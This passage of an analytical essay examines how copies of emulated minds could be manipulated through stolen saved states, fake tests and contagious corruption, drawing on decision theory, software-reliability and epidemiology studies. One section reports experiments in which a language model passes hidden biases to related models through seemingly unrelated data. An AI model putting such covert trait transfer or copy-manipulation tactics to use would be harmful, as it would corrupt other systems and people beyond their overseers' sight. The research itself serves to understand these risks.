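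The reasoning is somewhat persuasive. Suppose a captive would gain ten units of relief by betraying her clan if the threat is real, but would lose fifty units of standing if her clan is testing her. If she thinks the chance of a test is *s*, she expects to gain from betrayal only when 10(1 − *s*) is greater than 50*s*, that is, when *s* is below one in six. Even a selfish captive would therefore stay loyal if she had a modest suspicion of a test. If she also cares about what a real betrayal would do to the others, even less suspicion would be enough.

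The captor controls the captured copy's surroundings and can make them seem ordinary. Anna might be at her desk on a dull afternoon when a colleague asks for the building code, and nothing would suggest a test. If the captor gets a detail wrong and she becomes suspicious, he can correct it and restore her to an earlier state. When LoadBear suspects that someone has tampered with his surroundings, he sensibly assumes that they are watching and tries not to reveal what made him suspicious, so that they don't learn what to correct. He also does mental exercises to memorise the evidence, but these would not help, because a restore would erase the memory.

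A captor might also exploit the captive's loyalty by posing as an examiner from her clan and asking her to describe its emergency procedures in full. A captive who is eager to pass the test will answer carefully. This works better in a clan that often tests its members, because they are used to examiners.

The same uncertainty also endangers free copies. If an attacker convinces a free Anna that a payment is part of a drill, she may send real money because she expects no consequences. LoadBear behaves much the same whether or not he thinks his surroundings are real, and a clan could require its members to do the same.

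Hanson thinks it would usually cost too much to fill virtual worlds with active, intelligent characters, so the colleague at the door in a staged scene would have to be an actor or another emulation. But he also expects operators will usually copy whole teams together. A thief who stole the saved states of Anna's entire team could put her real colleagues in the scene, and they would not have to know that anything was wrong either.

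Hanson's inference therefore seems right about captives who face open threats in strange surroundings, but it gives much less reason to expect loyalty from a captive who thinks nothing unusual is happening.

### Predicting what the clan will accept

Clans negotiate over labour as units in Hanson's scenario, so an error in one negotiation could affect a very large number of workers.

Suppose a buyer would gain 100 from a year of the clan's work. He knows only that the lowest price the clan would accept is between 50 and 100, and he thinks every value in that range is equally likely. If he can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, he does best to offer 75. The clan would accept half the time, and his average gain would be 12.5.

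Now suppose he has a stolen copy of Anna with the same attitude to the work as the Anna who negotiates for the clan. She doesn't need to know any secret price. He restores her a few hundred times, makes a different offer each time and notes the lowest one she accepts. He then offers the clan slightly more than that, and it always accepts. His average gain doubles to 25, while the clan's falls from 6.25 to almost nothing. He hasn't had to threaten or deceive any free copy, and the clan may think he is just a skilled negotiator.

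This works only if the decision rests on Anna's temperament. If the clan sets its price by a vote, or from costs and rival offers that have changed since the theft, the captive can tell the buyer much less. The clan can also commit in advance to a published price. If that commitment is credible, the buyer gains nothing from knowing that Anna would have settled for less. Bostrom and Shulman observe that bargaining sometimes fails because threats and extortion are each side's best tactic at the time, and they suggest that AI could discourage such tactics by making commitments credible.

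If the negotiating Anna knows about the theft, she will probably bargain differently, for instance by refusing any offer that seems suspiciously well suited to her. The buyer can tell his captive about the theft too and see how she reacts. But he can't be sure she will react like the negotiator, who has had a day to discuss it with her colleagues.

### Personalities that everyone can study

Some clans could be studied without stealing a copy. A firm that had employed ten thousand Johns, from one of the leading clans in Hanson's scenario, could look up how often a John accepts a first offer and which kinds of manager he resents. Hanson expects emulations to show off less than we do, partly because others already know them so well. Fiction would add to this familiarity, because many characters in emulations' stories would come from well-known clans.

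Bostrom and Shulman see a possible problem with this kind of inference even without copies. They suggest that an AI that could build a detailed and accurate model of somebody's inner thoughts from easily observed public behaviour might violate that person's privacy merely by thinking.

An observer can't experiment as freely as a captor. He sees Johns only in ordinary situations, and they remember how he treated them, so he can't try a hundred cruel or fraudulent approaches without the clan hearing of it. But his data come from free Johns in real jobs, so he has less reason to worry about whether his findings apply to other free Johns. For bargaining, ordinary commercial records might be nearly as useful as a stolen mind. The Johns also learn about him, particularly if he belongs to a leading clan.

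Clans whose template is free for anyone to run are more exposed to manipulation. Hanson mentions "open source lovers" as one possible use for such templates, which would give every emulation an attractive minimum standard of romantic relationship. The most detailed example is the fictional LoadBear, whose free download includes reference data on his mental states and records of how various mental tweaks affect him. It also includes an introductory script, updated by his copies, that helps a new LoadBear adjust quickly to being an emulation. These materials are meant for honest employers, but they would be just as useful to someone trying to manipulate his copies.

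The manual also describes what LoadBear would do in dozens of situations. It lists his response to an offer to return him to a biological body as unknown, because nobody has yet run him in a false environment and made the offer. People in his world evidently do predict his behavior by deceiving copies of him. The manual also states that he would sacrifice as many of his copies as necessary to prevent a catastrophe that threatened humanity's existence, so anyone who wanted LoadBears to sacrifice themselves would know to fake such a threat.

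In the story, however, LoadBear is not easy to control. Software can induce religious experiences in him, but he knows this, so he does not count them as evidence for a religion. A human trafficking ring tries to modify him so that it can rent out his services and he won't report its crimes. The modification fails, and the police raids leave twenty damaged survivors whom nobody yet knows how to cure.

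LoadBear's protection depends on a bargain in which each copy works willingly if his owner lets him contact at least one outside party from a list that includes the Government of Canada. An owner who controls everything a copy sees could impersonate that government. A new copy would find the impersonation hard to expose, because he remembers nothing after LoadBear's death in 2028 and any passwords LoadBear prepared before then are now public.

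In "Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm in the form of an encyclopedia article, a man loses control of the first working scan of his own brain, and copies of it spread freely. After decades of practice, users know what to tell each copy when it wakes so that it will work. They also have standard procedures for making less cooperative scans comply. Anyone can run the mind in LoadBear's story too, but people there use much of what they learn from the copies to help later ones, whereas users in "Lena" use it to get more work out of them. Together the stories illustrate how the same knowledge could serve either purpose, though neither is evidence of how emulations would behave.

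### How much it helps to know the audience

Researchers have measured how much a persuader gains from knowing something about a human audience, though human listeners can't be restarted as a captured copy can. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues published three field experiments on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. They inferred people's extraversion or openness to experience from the pages those people had liked, then showed them advertisements that did or did not suit that trait. Suitable advertisements got up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases, but the underlying rates were tiny. The beauty-product advertisements reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or roughly one for every 8,000 people.

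Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that these experiments did not assign advertisements at random. Facebook's software chose who within each target group saw which advertisement, favouring people who seemed likely to respond. The people who saw the matching advertisements may therefore have differed from those who saw the others. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. The objection still seems serious, because the design could not rule out such differences.

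Two experiments published in 2025 tested language models as persuaders. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some debaters basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 per cent compared with human debaters who lacked them (95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 161 per cent). Without the facts, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models with nearly 77,000 participants on 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual shifted opinions by less than one extra percentage point on average, a smaller effect than that of training the model to persuade or changing its instructions.

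The larger study deserves more weight, and it suggests that knowing a few facts about someone gives a persuader little help. A thief who only read Anna's file would probably not gain much. But these experiments tested broad traits and demographic facts. None tested an appeal hundreds of times on its intended target, as a saved state would permit. They therefore leave *t* unknown, and the claim that stolen copies would give an attacker great persuasive power rests on the theory of copying, with no measurements to support it.

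### The clan's study of itself

Good encryption of its saved states could spare a clan many captures, but it would not make the remaining ones less harmful.

The clan can also test a captor's methods on its own members before he uses them. A few Annas might volunteer to be deceived, tempted and argued with, so that the whole clan could learn which approaches worked. Anna can judge from her own feelings whether a copy of her would agree to this. LoadBear's copies do something similar less formally. Those who have served humiliating owners meet and share tips, and one has written a survival guide for copies in war zones or on pirate servers.

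The clan can't learn everything from volunteers. An Anna who has agreed to an experiment may react differently from one who is really afraid, unless the clan makes her forget that she agreed. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, particularly when someone has engineered the consent. A clan that picked its most obliging saved state and copied it for every unpleasant experiment would come close to engineering consent. A decent clan would also refuse to test torture, so it would know least about methods that a ruthless captor would readily use.

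An attacker needs only one lever that the clan has not neutralised. Suppose Anna's mind has twenty strong levers and a captor has a 50 per cent chance of finding each. If the clan has found and neutralised 90 per cent of them, and the two searches are independent, the chance that a particular lever is both known to the captor and still working is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. The chance that he has at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. To bring this below 10 per cent, the clan would have to neutralise about 99 per cent of the levers. These figures probably overstate the risk in one way, because both sides are likely to find the obvious levers first, so the captor will often miss the same ones as the clan. They are probably too hopeful about neutralising levers, since Anna may still be moved by an appeal that she has been taught to recognise.

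A complete written list of the appeals that work on Anna would also be dangerous, because it would save a thief most of his research. A general habit, such as waiting a day before acting on any unfamiliar appeal and discussing it with someone first, requires no such list and gives some protection against effective appeals that nobody has discovered yet. Bostrom and Shulman propose a related safeguard against harmful changes to a mind, in which an earlier saved state observes the effects of a change and then approves or vetoes it. An Anna saved before a persuasive conversation could judge its results in the same way. A captor could test his approach on her too, but it would then have to work both on the Anna he meant to convert and on one who was looking for signs of manipulation.

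The captor probably gains more from this kind of study just after a theft that nobody has noticed, if the clan has never examined its own weaknesses. His copy is recent, so what he learns should still apply to the free Annas, and they are unprepared. The advantage should shift over time as his copy becomes less like the free ones, while the clan can keep studying its current members and the approaches strangers actually try on them. With enough members and a few years of work, the clan could well know its own mind better than he does.

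LoadBear's clan would have more difficulty. Anyone can start a new LoadBear at any time, and every new copy starts in the same state, so what an attacker learns about new copies never goes out of date. Attackers can also read any advice the clan publishes for those copies.

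## Shared weaknesses and the spread of corruption

An attacker who has found an approach that works on Anna still has to reach the other copies. He can try it on each of them himself, for instance by sending them all the same letter on the same morning, or he can use it on one copy and leave her to win over the rest.

The copies all fall for the letter because they all received it and share the same flaw. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The convert's corruption spreads from copy to copy, like an infection, so it needs a different defence. If the clan stops its members from talking to each other, a corrupted Anna can't recruit anyone. But this doesn't weaken the letter, and may make it more effective, because the copies can't ask each other whether they got one too.

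### One lever for all five holders

A clan that splits a secret among five copies, so that any three can recover it, faces a 0.86 per cent chance of a leak if each holder has an independent 10 per cent chance of capture. Now add a 5 per cent chance that the attacker has a lever that works on all five holders. In that case he gets every share. In the other 95 per cent of cases the old figure still applies, so

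P(leak) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058.

The chance of a leak is now 5.8 per cent, nearly seven times what it was before, and most of that risk comes from the lever. Adding holders or raising the threshold would hardly help. Even if recovering the secret took all five shares, the chance would still be just over 5 per cent.

A real lever would probably fail on some copies. Suppose it works on each holder independently with probability *t*, the transfer rate from captive to free copy. If *t* is 0.8, the attacker gets three or more of the five shares 94 per cent of the time, but if *t* is 0.3, he gets them only 16 per cent of the time. An attacker who needs shares from several copies depends heavily on a reliable lever, so moderate divergence among the holders can protect the secret quite well.

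### Strangers who make the same mistakes

Software engineers have some evidence on how often people fail together when they share no past. It comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and do so independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

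Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students wrote 27 versions without discussing the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it, and then ran on a million more. The researchers compared each version's output with that of an older program that had already passed several million tests.

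Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. The test statistic in the paper implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 joint failures, roughly a tenth as many.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked only one of these values. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people into the same error.

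Copies of one programmer would share those errors as well as her personal ones. If Anna believes that comparing cosines is always safe, 27 copies of her would probably all write the same fault into their code, and a vote among them would confirm it.

Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. In the original paper, the researchers say that they tested only one small program written by students and that the result may not extend to others. They conclude only that the method may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it is useless. Even partial independence helped a great deal in the experiment, since no more than eight of the 27 versions ever failed together and a majority vote of all 27 would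 have been right on every one of the million tests.

A clan could not easily find out how independent its members are. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for software which must almost never fail, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, because the failures are too rare to observe. Any reasonable programme of tests would likewise miss a manipulation that works on every Anna, but only in a situation that arises once in a million days.

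### The dispute over software monoculture

In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security specialists applied the common-cause argument to the world's computers (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk. When most computers run the same operating system, one flaw exposes most of them to the same attack. They said the reasons for avoiding such uniformity were "just as reasonable and obvious as avoiding monoculture in farming", and they wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy.

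The report was poorly received partly because its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a trade body already campaigning against Microsoft. Geer lost his job at the security company @Stake. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, the company said he had not obtained its approval. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a national and global risk but found both the report and the press coverage of it unsatisfactory. The usual reply to the report's argument is that one system is cheaper to learn, monitor and patch than several.

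Three years later, Microsoft announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to add some diversity, and Geer felt "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). The best-known technique places the parts of a program at random positions in each computer's memory. An attack that needs a certain instruction at a certain address may then work on one machine but only crash the next. The program still does the same job on every machine, so users keep the convenience of a single system.

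Vista's change supports the claim that sameness helps attackers, though it doesn't show that the world would have been safer with several competing operating systems. A clan could use the same technique, with the same effect, on the software that runs its members. It wouldn't protect them against persuasion, because an appeal to Anna's guilt about her brother doesn't depend on where in memory the computer stores that guilt.

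### When a corrupted copy recruits others

Epidemiologists describe the growth of an outbreak by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new cases each case causes while nearly everyone is still healthy. For a clan, *R* is the number of times a corrupted copy tries to win over another copy, multiplied by the chance that each attempt succeeds.

Suppose a corrupted Anna tries to corrupt five others before the clan stops her or she runs out of opportunities, and each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success. Then *R* is 1.5, and ten corrupted copies corrupt about fifteen more, who corrupt another 22 or 23. If the chance is 15 per cent, *R* is 0.75 and each round is smaller than the last. An outbreak that starts with one copy then corrupts about four on average, including the first, before it dies out.

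Growth above *R* = 1 doesn't continue until everyone is corrupted, because more and more attempts fall on copies who are corrupted already. In the simplest model, where all copies mix at random, let *z* be the fraction of the clan that the outbreak eventually reaches. Each copy then meets on average *Rz* attempts that would convert her, and she escapes all of them with probability e^(−*Rz*). The fraction that does not escape is *z* itself, so

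*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*).

For *R* = 1.5 the solution is about 0.58, so an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 58 per cent of the clan. Some outbreaks never take hold, because a first copy that makes five attempts, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, has a 17 per cent chance of converting nobody.

Trust can give a corrupted copy more opportunities and make each attempt more likely to succeed. Members of a clan may open each other's messages first, let each other into buildings and accounts, and skip the checks they would apply to a stranger. A corrupted copy of Anna knows what persuaded her and can put it in words that sound like the listener's own thoughts. The listener also has a fair reason to give way, because if one Anna spent a day on a question and changed her mind, another who spent the same day on it would probably change hers too. Accepting the conclusion saves the listener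 that work, but she skips the reading that might have let her notice the trick.

If trust doubled the contacts to ten and left the chance at 30 per cent, *R* would be 3 and the outbreak would reach about 94 per cent of the clan. Even with *R* at 1.5, an outbreak needs perhaps forty rounds to spread from one copy through a clan of a million. If each round takes a subjective day and the clan runs at a thousand times human speed, forty rounds take just under an hour of clock time. Human supervisors might not learn of the outbreak until it was over, but emulated guards running at the clan's speed would have forty subjective days to respond.

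Random mixing is the model's least realistic assumption. A clan would have teams, and an outbreak might spread through one team without reaching the next. The model also gives every attempt the same chance of success, which ignores the fact that copies share the same susceptibilities. Suppose an appeal has a 60 per cent chance of persuading anyone with a susceptible personality, and half of all personalities are susceptible. In a mixed population, on average only half of a corrupted person's five contacts can be persuaded. *R* is 5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5, and an outbreak reaches 58 per cent of the susceptible half, or 29 per cent of everybody. In a clan, either every member is susceptible or none is, with equal probability. *R* is 3 or zero, and an outbreak reaches about 94 per cent of the members or stops at once. The clan's average loss is 47 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in the mixed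 population.

### Crops and insect colonies

Farming provides a large-scale example of the common-cause pattern. In 1970 a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, destroyed about 15 per cent of the American corn crop, a loss of US$1.0 billion, according to Bruns's *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (2017). *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16 per cent, or some $8 billion in current terms.

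The plants shared a weakness. Seed companies used a type of cytoplasm (the part of a cell outside its nucleus) from a Texas line that stopped plants from producing fertile pollen, which saved the cost of removing tassels by hand to control which plants fertilised which. By one estimate, 85 to 90 per cent of the 1970 crop had this cytoplasm, and a new race of the fungus attacked these plants unusually severely.

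Plant scientists in Wisconsin had already seen a warning with another disease, yellow leaf blight. The University of Wisconsin's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes how they planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except that some had the Texas cytoplasm. Only those lines were susceptible.

Farmers grew many different hybrids in 1970, so counting varieties would have overstated the crop's safety. Copies who have lived apart for thirty years could also seem safer than they are. They may differ in work, friends and politics but still share a childhood fear, and that one fear may be enough for an attacker to exploit.

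Honeybees allow a more controlled comparison, because a queen who mates with many drones produces genetically varied workers. In *Queen promiscuity lowers disease within honeybee colonies*, Seeley and Tarpy (2007) artificially inseminated queens with sperm from either one drone or ten, then exposed their colonies to the bacterium that causes American foulbrood, a deadly disease of bee larvae. There were 24 colonies with ten fathers and 25 with one, according to Cornell University's account, *Queen bee promiscuity boosts hive health* (2006). By the end of the summer, the genetically varied colonies were stronger and had markedly less disease on average.

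*Genetic diversity within honeybee colonies prevents severe infections and promotes colony growth* (Tarpy, 2003) reports an earlier experiment with a fungus that kills developing bees. Disease levels varied less among genetically diverse colonies than among uniform ones, and Tarpy suggests that diversity may help by preventing severe infections. Similarly, extreme outcomes are more common in the clan than in the mixed population because the clan's members are so alike.

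*Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 102 studies and found mixed results. In experiments, genetic diversity reduced parasitism by about 50 per cent among crops and about 20 per cent among other organisms. Surveys of natural populations showed no consistent relationship between the two. One possible reason is that parasites that attack common types leave rare ones to multiply, so heavy parasitism can itself increase diversity.

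Other studies found no benefit from genetic diversity. Aguero, Eyer and Vargo (2020), in *Increased genetic diversity from colony merging in termites does not improve survival*, merged termite colonies and exposed them to a fungus. The merged colonies survived only as well as either the more susceptible or the more resistant of the original colonies. Bensch, O'Connor and Cornwallis (2021), in *Living with relatives offsets the harm caused by pathogens in natural populations*, report that close relatedness is associated with fewer pathogens among Pharaoh ants.

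That review covers 75 studies of 56 species and also measures what relatives gain from each other. In studies that controlled exposure to disease, the effect of close relatedness on mortality was clearly more harmful when pathogens were present than when they were absent, although neither effect alone was reliably different from zero. In species that normally live with kin, relatedness reduced mortality when pathogens were absent, but this benefit disappeared when pathogens were present. If clans are at all similar, whether sameness is good for them will depend on how many attackers they face.

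The experiments support the general claim that shared susceptibility makes a group easier to attack, but their percentages can't be applied to emulations. Bees with one father are sisters, whereas newly made copies are identical. Copies then diverge through experience, which genetic diversity doesn't measure. A fungus also depends on a chance mutation, while a human attacker can search for a weakness on purpose and choose the clan where finding one would bring the greatest gain. Clan members can discuss the problem, which gives them an advantage over corn.

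### Hidden traits in related language models

Experiments on language models suggest that one copy might also corrupt another through seemingly unrelated data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues gave one model a bias towards a particular animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, filtered out everything else and trained a second model on the numbers. The second model often acquired the bias, but mainly when both had started as the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the test on small models with known histories. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of the students ended up more biased than every untreated control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting values and the order of their training data, 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point. Vo, Nguyen and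 colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, found that the effect can last. When they passed a preference for owls down ten generations of fresh copies, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100 per cent to 56 after one step and 21 by the tenth. The effect also seems fragile, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they retrained the whole model instead of a small add-on, though Tang and colleagues did obtain it with whole-model training.

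Emulated people may not be vulnerable to this kind of influence. When researchers train a student model on a teacher model's output, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the student to make that output more likely. If both models began with the same numbers, an adjustment that brings their outputs closer also tends to make the student more like the teacher in other ways. An Anna who reads another Anna's accounts learns as humans do, not through this process, and nobody has shown that even identical twins pick up tastes by reading numbers the other wrote down. The result would become more relevant if operators could train emulations directly on recordings of other copies. In ordinary conversation, the clan has more reason to worry about arguments its members understand than about hidden influence of this kind.

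### One diagnosis and one repair

Sameness also helps the defenders. If one Anna falls for a forged letter and the clan works out why, the explanation should apply to the other Annas too, whereas strangers might each need a different one. This benefit depends on *t*, just as the attack does, and shrinks as the copies diverge.

Templates make some weaknesses very quick to fix. An operator could take one rested Anna, explain the trick to her, let her practise against it and save her as the new template. Every copy started from that template would know the trick. In a clan whose workers last an hour, nearly the whole workforce would know it within an hour.

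An imperfect repair can stop contagion if it brings *R* below 1, which means protecting more than a fraction 1 − 1/*R* of the clan. That is more than one third of the members for *R* = 1.5 and more than two thirds for *R* = 3. A warning that cuts the chance of conversion from 30 per cent to 15 per cent would also end the first outbreak, without making anybody immune.

The corn blight also supports this side of the argument. The epidemic lasted a single year. Breeders knew which component had failed, and North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* describes how seed without the Texas cytoplasm saved the following harvest. Workers had to remove the tassels by hand again, and the hybrids did not perform as well, but this one change worked across the crop.

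A single large clan can have the same average losses as several smaller ones, but its losses are rarer and larger. Suppose one workforce has 1,000 copies of one person and another has ten clans of 100, each copied from a different person. In any year, an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw in a given personality, and he then corrupts 60 per cent of the people who have it before anyone repairs it. The single clan has a 10 per cent chance of losing 600 members and loses none in other years, an average of 60 a year. Each of the ten clans has the same chance of losing 60 members, so their combined losses also average 60 a year.

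The average loss is equal because each flaw in the single clan affects ten times as many people, but there are only a tenth as many flaws to find. The single clan can reduce its average loss to 10 people a year if it puts all its defensive effort into its one personality and so repairs the flaw after 10 per cent of its members have fallen. But the attacker can also justify putting more effort into a search, because it now gives him access to 1,000 people instead of 100.

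Sameness is therefore a good choice for a clan that expects to survive its first losses and learn from them, but a bad one if a single loss can be fatal, for instance because whoever controls 501 of the 1,000 members controls the clan's money. On the original figures, an attacker gains control of at least 501 members of the single clan in one year out of ten. To do the same across ten separate clans, the attacker would have to find at least nine flaws in the same year, which has a probability of about one in 100 million.

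The effect of uniformity also depends on whether the attacker can adapt. *Host–parasite genotypic interactions in the honey bee* notes that a uniform group made up entirely of resistant individuals will have the lowest infection levels if the parasite doesn't vary. Uniformity likewise helps a clan against a repeated attack it already understands, but if the attacker keeps finding new approaches, the clan has to fix each new weakness before he has exploited it widely.

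Warning copies about a way to manipulate them psychologically protects them less than changing a passphrase or patching the emulation program. A single repair for all copies therefore works best for the weaknesses that have least to do with the copies being the same person.

The means of repair can itself cause many copies to fail together. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to restore many of the machines by hand. In a clan, an attacker who could alter the lesson before the operator saved the new template would corrupt every later copy without having to persuade a second Anna. An attacker who could forge the clan's warnings could send a false message that every Anna would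 read and believe.

The repair also does not reach copies that missed the warning, such as the archive that an operator saved in April or a courier who has been out of contact since before the warning. If the clan restarts the archived Anna after an accident, she will be as easy to deceive as the first victim was, and the others may trust her as if she had been warned.

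## Why copies might trust one another

Clan members may skip checks on each other that they would apply to a stranger, which makes it easy for a corrupted copy to get in. Skipping them could still be sensible if copies have unusually good reasons to trust one another. Hanson thinks they would, and he expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust families or identical twins. This is why the clans he describes can share debts and legal liability.

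Copies of one mind might trust one another for four reasons. A copy can predict another by asking what she would do herself. Copies may care about each other or about the same cause. Their choices may be correlated, so each can expect the other to choose as she does. And if a template has passed loyalty tests, the results should apply to every copy made from it.

### Predicting another copy by introspection

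If Anna.1 wants to know whether Anna.2 would read her private letters, she can ask herself whether she would read Anna.2's. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, suggests that copies would also misunderstand each other less than other people do, because they would be less likely to attach different concepts to the same words.

Twins provide some evidence that similar people can predict each other. In tests of tacit coordination, two people try to give the same answers without conferring. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* reports that 53 pairs of identical twins aged 7 to 13 agreed more than 85 fraternal pairs or 42 pairs of same-age unrelated siblings. *Meeting of minds* (McGuire, Marelich and colleagues, 2014) found the same advantage among 43 identical and 34 fraternal pairs aged 12 to 59. Scientific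 American's *Fair Play in the Genes* describes a study in which twins chose the smallest share of a pot of money they would accept from another player. One twin's minimum helped predict the other's in identical pairs but not in fraternal pairs.

An accurate prediction is a reason for trust only when it is favourable. If Anna.1 knows that she would read another copy's letters, she should lock hers away.

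The argument also assumes that Anna knows herself, and people seem to know themselves least well under the kinds of pressure an attacker would apply. Sotala cites research by the psychologist George Loewenstein, who found that people who are calm often overestimate how much self-control they will have when they are emotional. Anna at her desk may be certain that no threat would make her give up the archive key. Anna.2 would probably be just as certain, but her agreement adds almost no evidence because both guesses come from the same memories. A colleague who once saw Anna panic might predict her behavior better than either of them.

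Introspection also becomes a less accurate guide to another copy as the two diverge. After ten years apart, Anna.1 is still consulting her own mind, and she can't learn from it how much Anna.2's has changed.

### Caring about other copies

Prediction is less important if Anna.2 does not want to harm Anna.1. Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness (direct links such as memories) and continuity (overlapping chains of those links), not identity itself. Someone who agrees with Parfit may feel that she survives in any close copy. Shulman also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person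 dies.

As he notes, the survey asked only about a person's successor. Two copies running at the same time are more like siblings. Anna could believe she would survive the machine and still feel little for another Anna working in the next building.

Shulman has a partial answer. If Anna cares equally about the two copies she is about to become, she would probably want them to care equally about each other, since any conflict between them would hurt her. So even someone who cares only about her own future has a reason to cultivate affection between her copies. But she would have to succeed before she is copied, and nobody knows whether such training would work.

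But people also want many things for themselves. Two Annas may agree about politics and still compete for one promotion. Copying could create disputes that twins never have, because both Annas remember buying the same flat and marrying the same man. Sotala accepts that emulations might cooperate no better than people do now. He cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument that members of large groups tend to leave the work to others because one person's contribution makes little difference. Sotala's "perfect co-operation" requires minds without self-interest, and a faithful emulation of Anna would be as self-interested as she is.

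A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post similarly argued that what copies value matters more than whether they share values. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, sharing that belief doesn't help the clan. A shared cause avoids this problem, but the clan would have to be copied from someone who puts a cause ahead of her own life.

### The prisoner's dilemma between duplicates

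Selfish copies might still cooperate if each expected the other to choose as she did. *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two copies, Anna.1 and Anna.2, who sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. They know they reason alike, and neither can influence the other.

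Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best results. In *Causal decision theory*, Joyce (2016) sets out the usual argument for defecting, that your choice has no effect on your twin's and you do better by defecting whatever your twin does. Here Anna.1 gains $1,000 by defecting, whichever choice the twin makes.

Under evidential decision theory, the right act is the one that would be the best news. Let *c* be the probability that Anna.2 makes the same choice as Anna.1. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × *c* on average, and defecting is worth $1,000 × *c* + $1,001,000 × (1 − *c*). Cooperating is better if *c* is above 0.5005, so the two choices need to match only slightly more than half the time.

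The threshold is this low because the reward for cooperation is so large. With payoffs of 3 for defecting alone, 2 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and 0 for cooperating alone, *c* would have to exceed 0.75. People in Hey and Orme's experiment repeated only about three quarters of their own choices between gambles, so with ordinary rewards even fresh copies might not be alike enough for the argument to work.

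David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoners' dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you may take a thousand dollars, but you also receive a million only if a predictor foresaw that you would leave the thousand. Lewis pointed out that the ideal way to predict you is to put a replica of you in a replica of your situation and see what it does. A captor who rehearses an offer on a stolen copy is doing much the same.

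Lewis would take the thousand because, as he argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the million either awaits you already or doesn't, and you have no choice about that. Two Annas who followed him would get $1,000 each, while two who accepted the evidential argument would get $1 million each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the principle behind his position: a good decision aims at a good outcome, not at evidence of one.

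Others think the link between duplicates gives them a kind of control. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines walking up to what looks like a giant mirror and touching flesh. The universe turns out to be symmetrical and deterministic, with his exact double on the other side, and he asks whether he has twice the power he thought he had. *Cheating Death in Damascus* favours a third approach, functional decision theory, which considers logical as well as causal dependencies. If two Annas work through the same reasoning, its result settles what both do. On this view, each Anna can rely on that link but should ignore correlations that arise in other ways.

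Philosophers still disagree, but a clan could avoid much of the dispute by acting before the branch point, when Anna's arrangements affect both copies. If she can bind them to cooperate, each will receive $999,000 more than if both defected, so even a causal decision theorist should bind them. If the arrangement doesn't bind them, the argument for defecting applies again once they are in separate rooms.

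How much correlated choice protects a clan also depends on how an attacker makes his offer. He might offer a bribe to all 1,000 members at once, where each member who accepts gains 10 units but each acceptance takes 0.02 units from every member. An Anna who considers only the effects of her own choice expects a net gain of 9.98 from accepting. But if everyone accepts, each member gains 10 and loses 20, a net loss of 10. An evidential reasoner who expects the others to choose as she does will therefore refuse.

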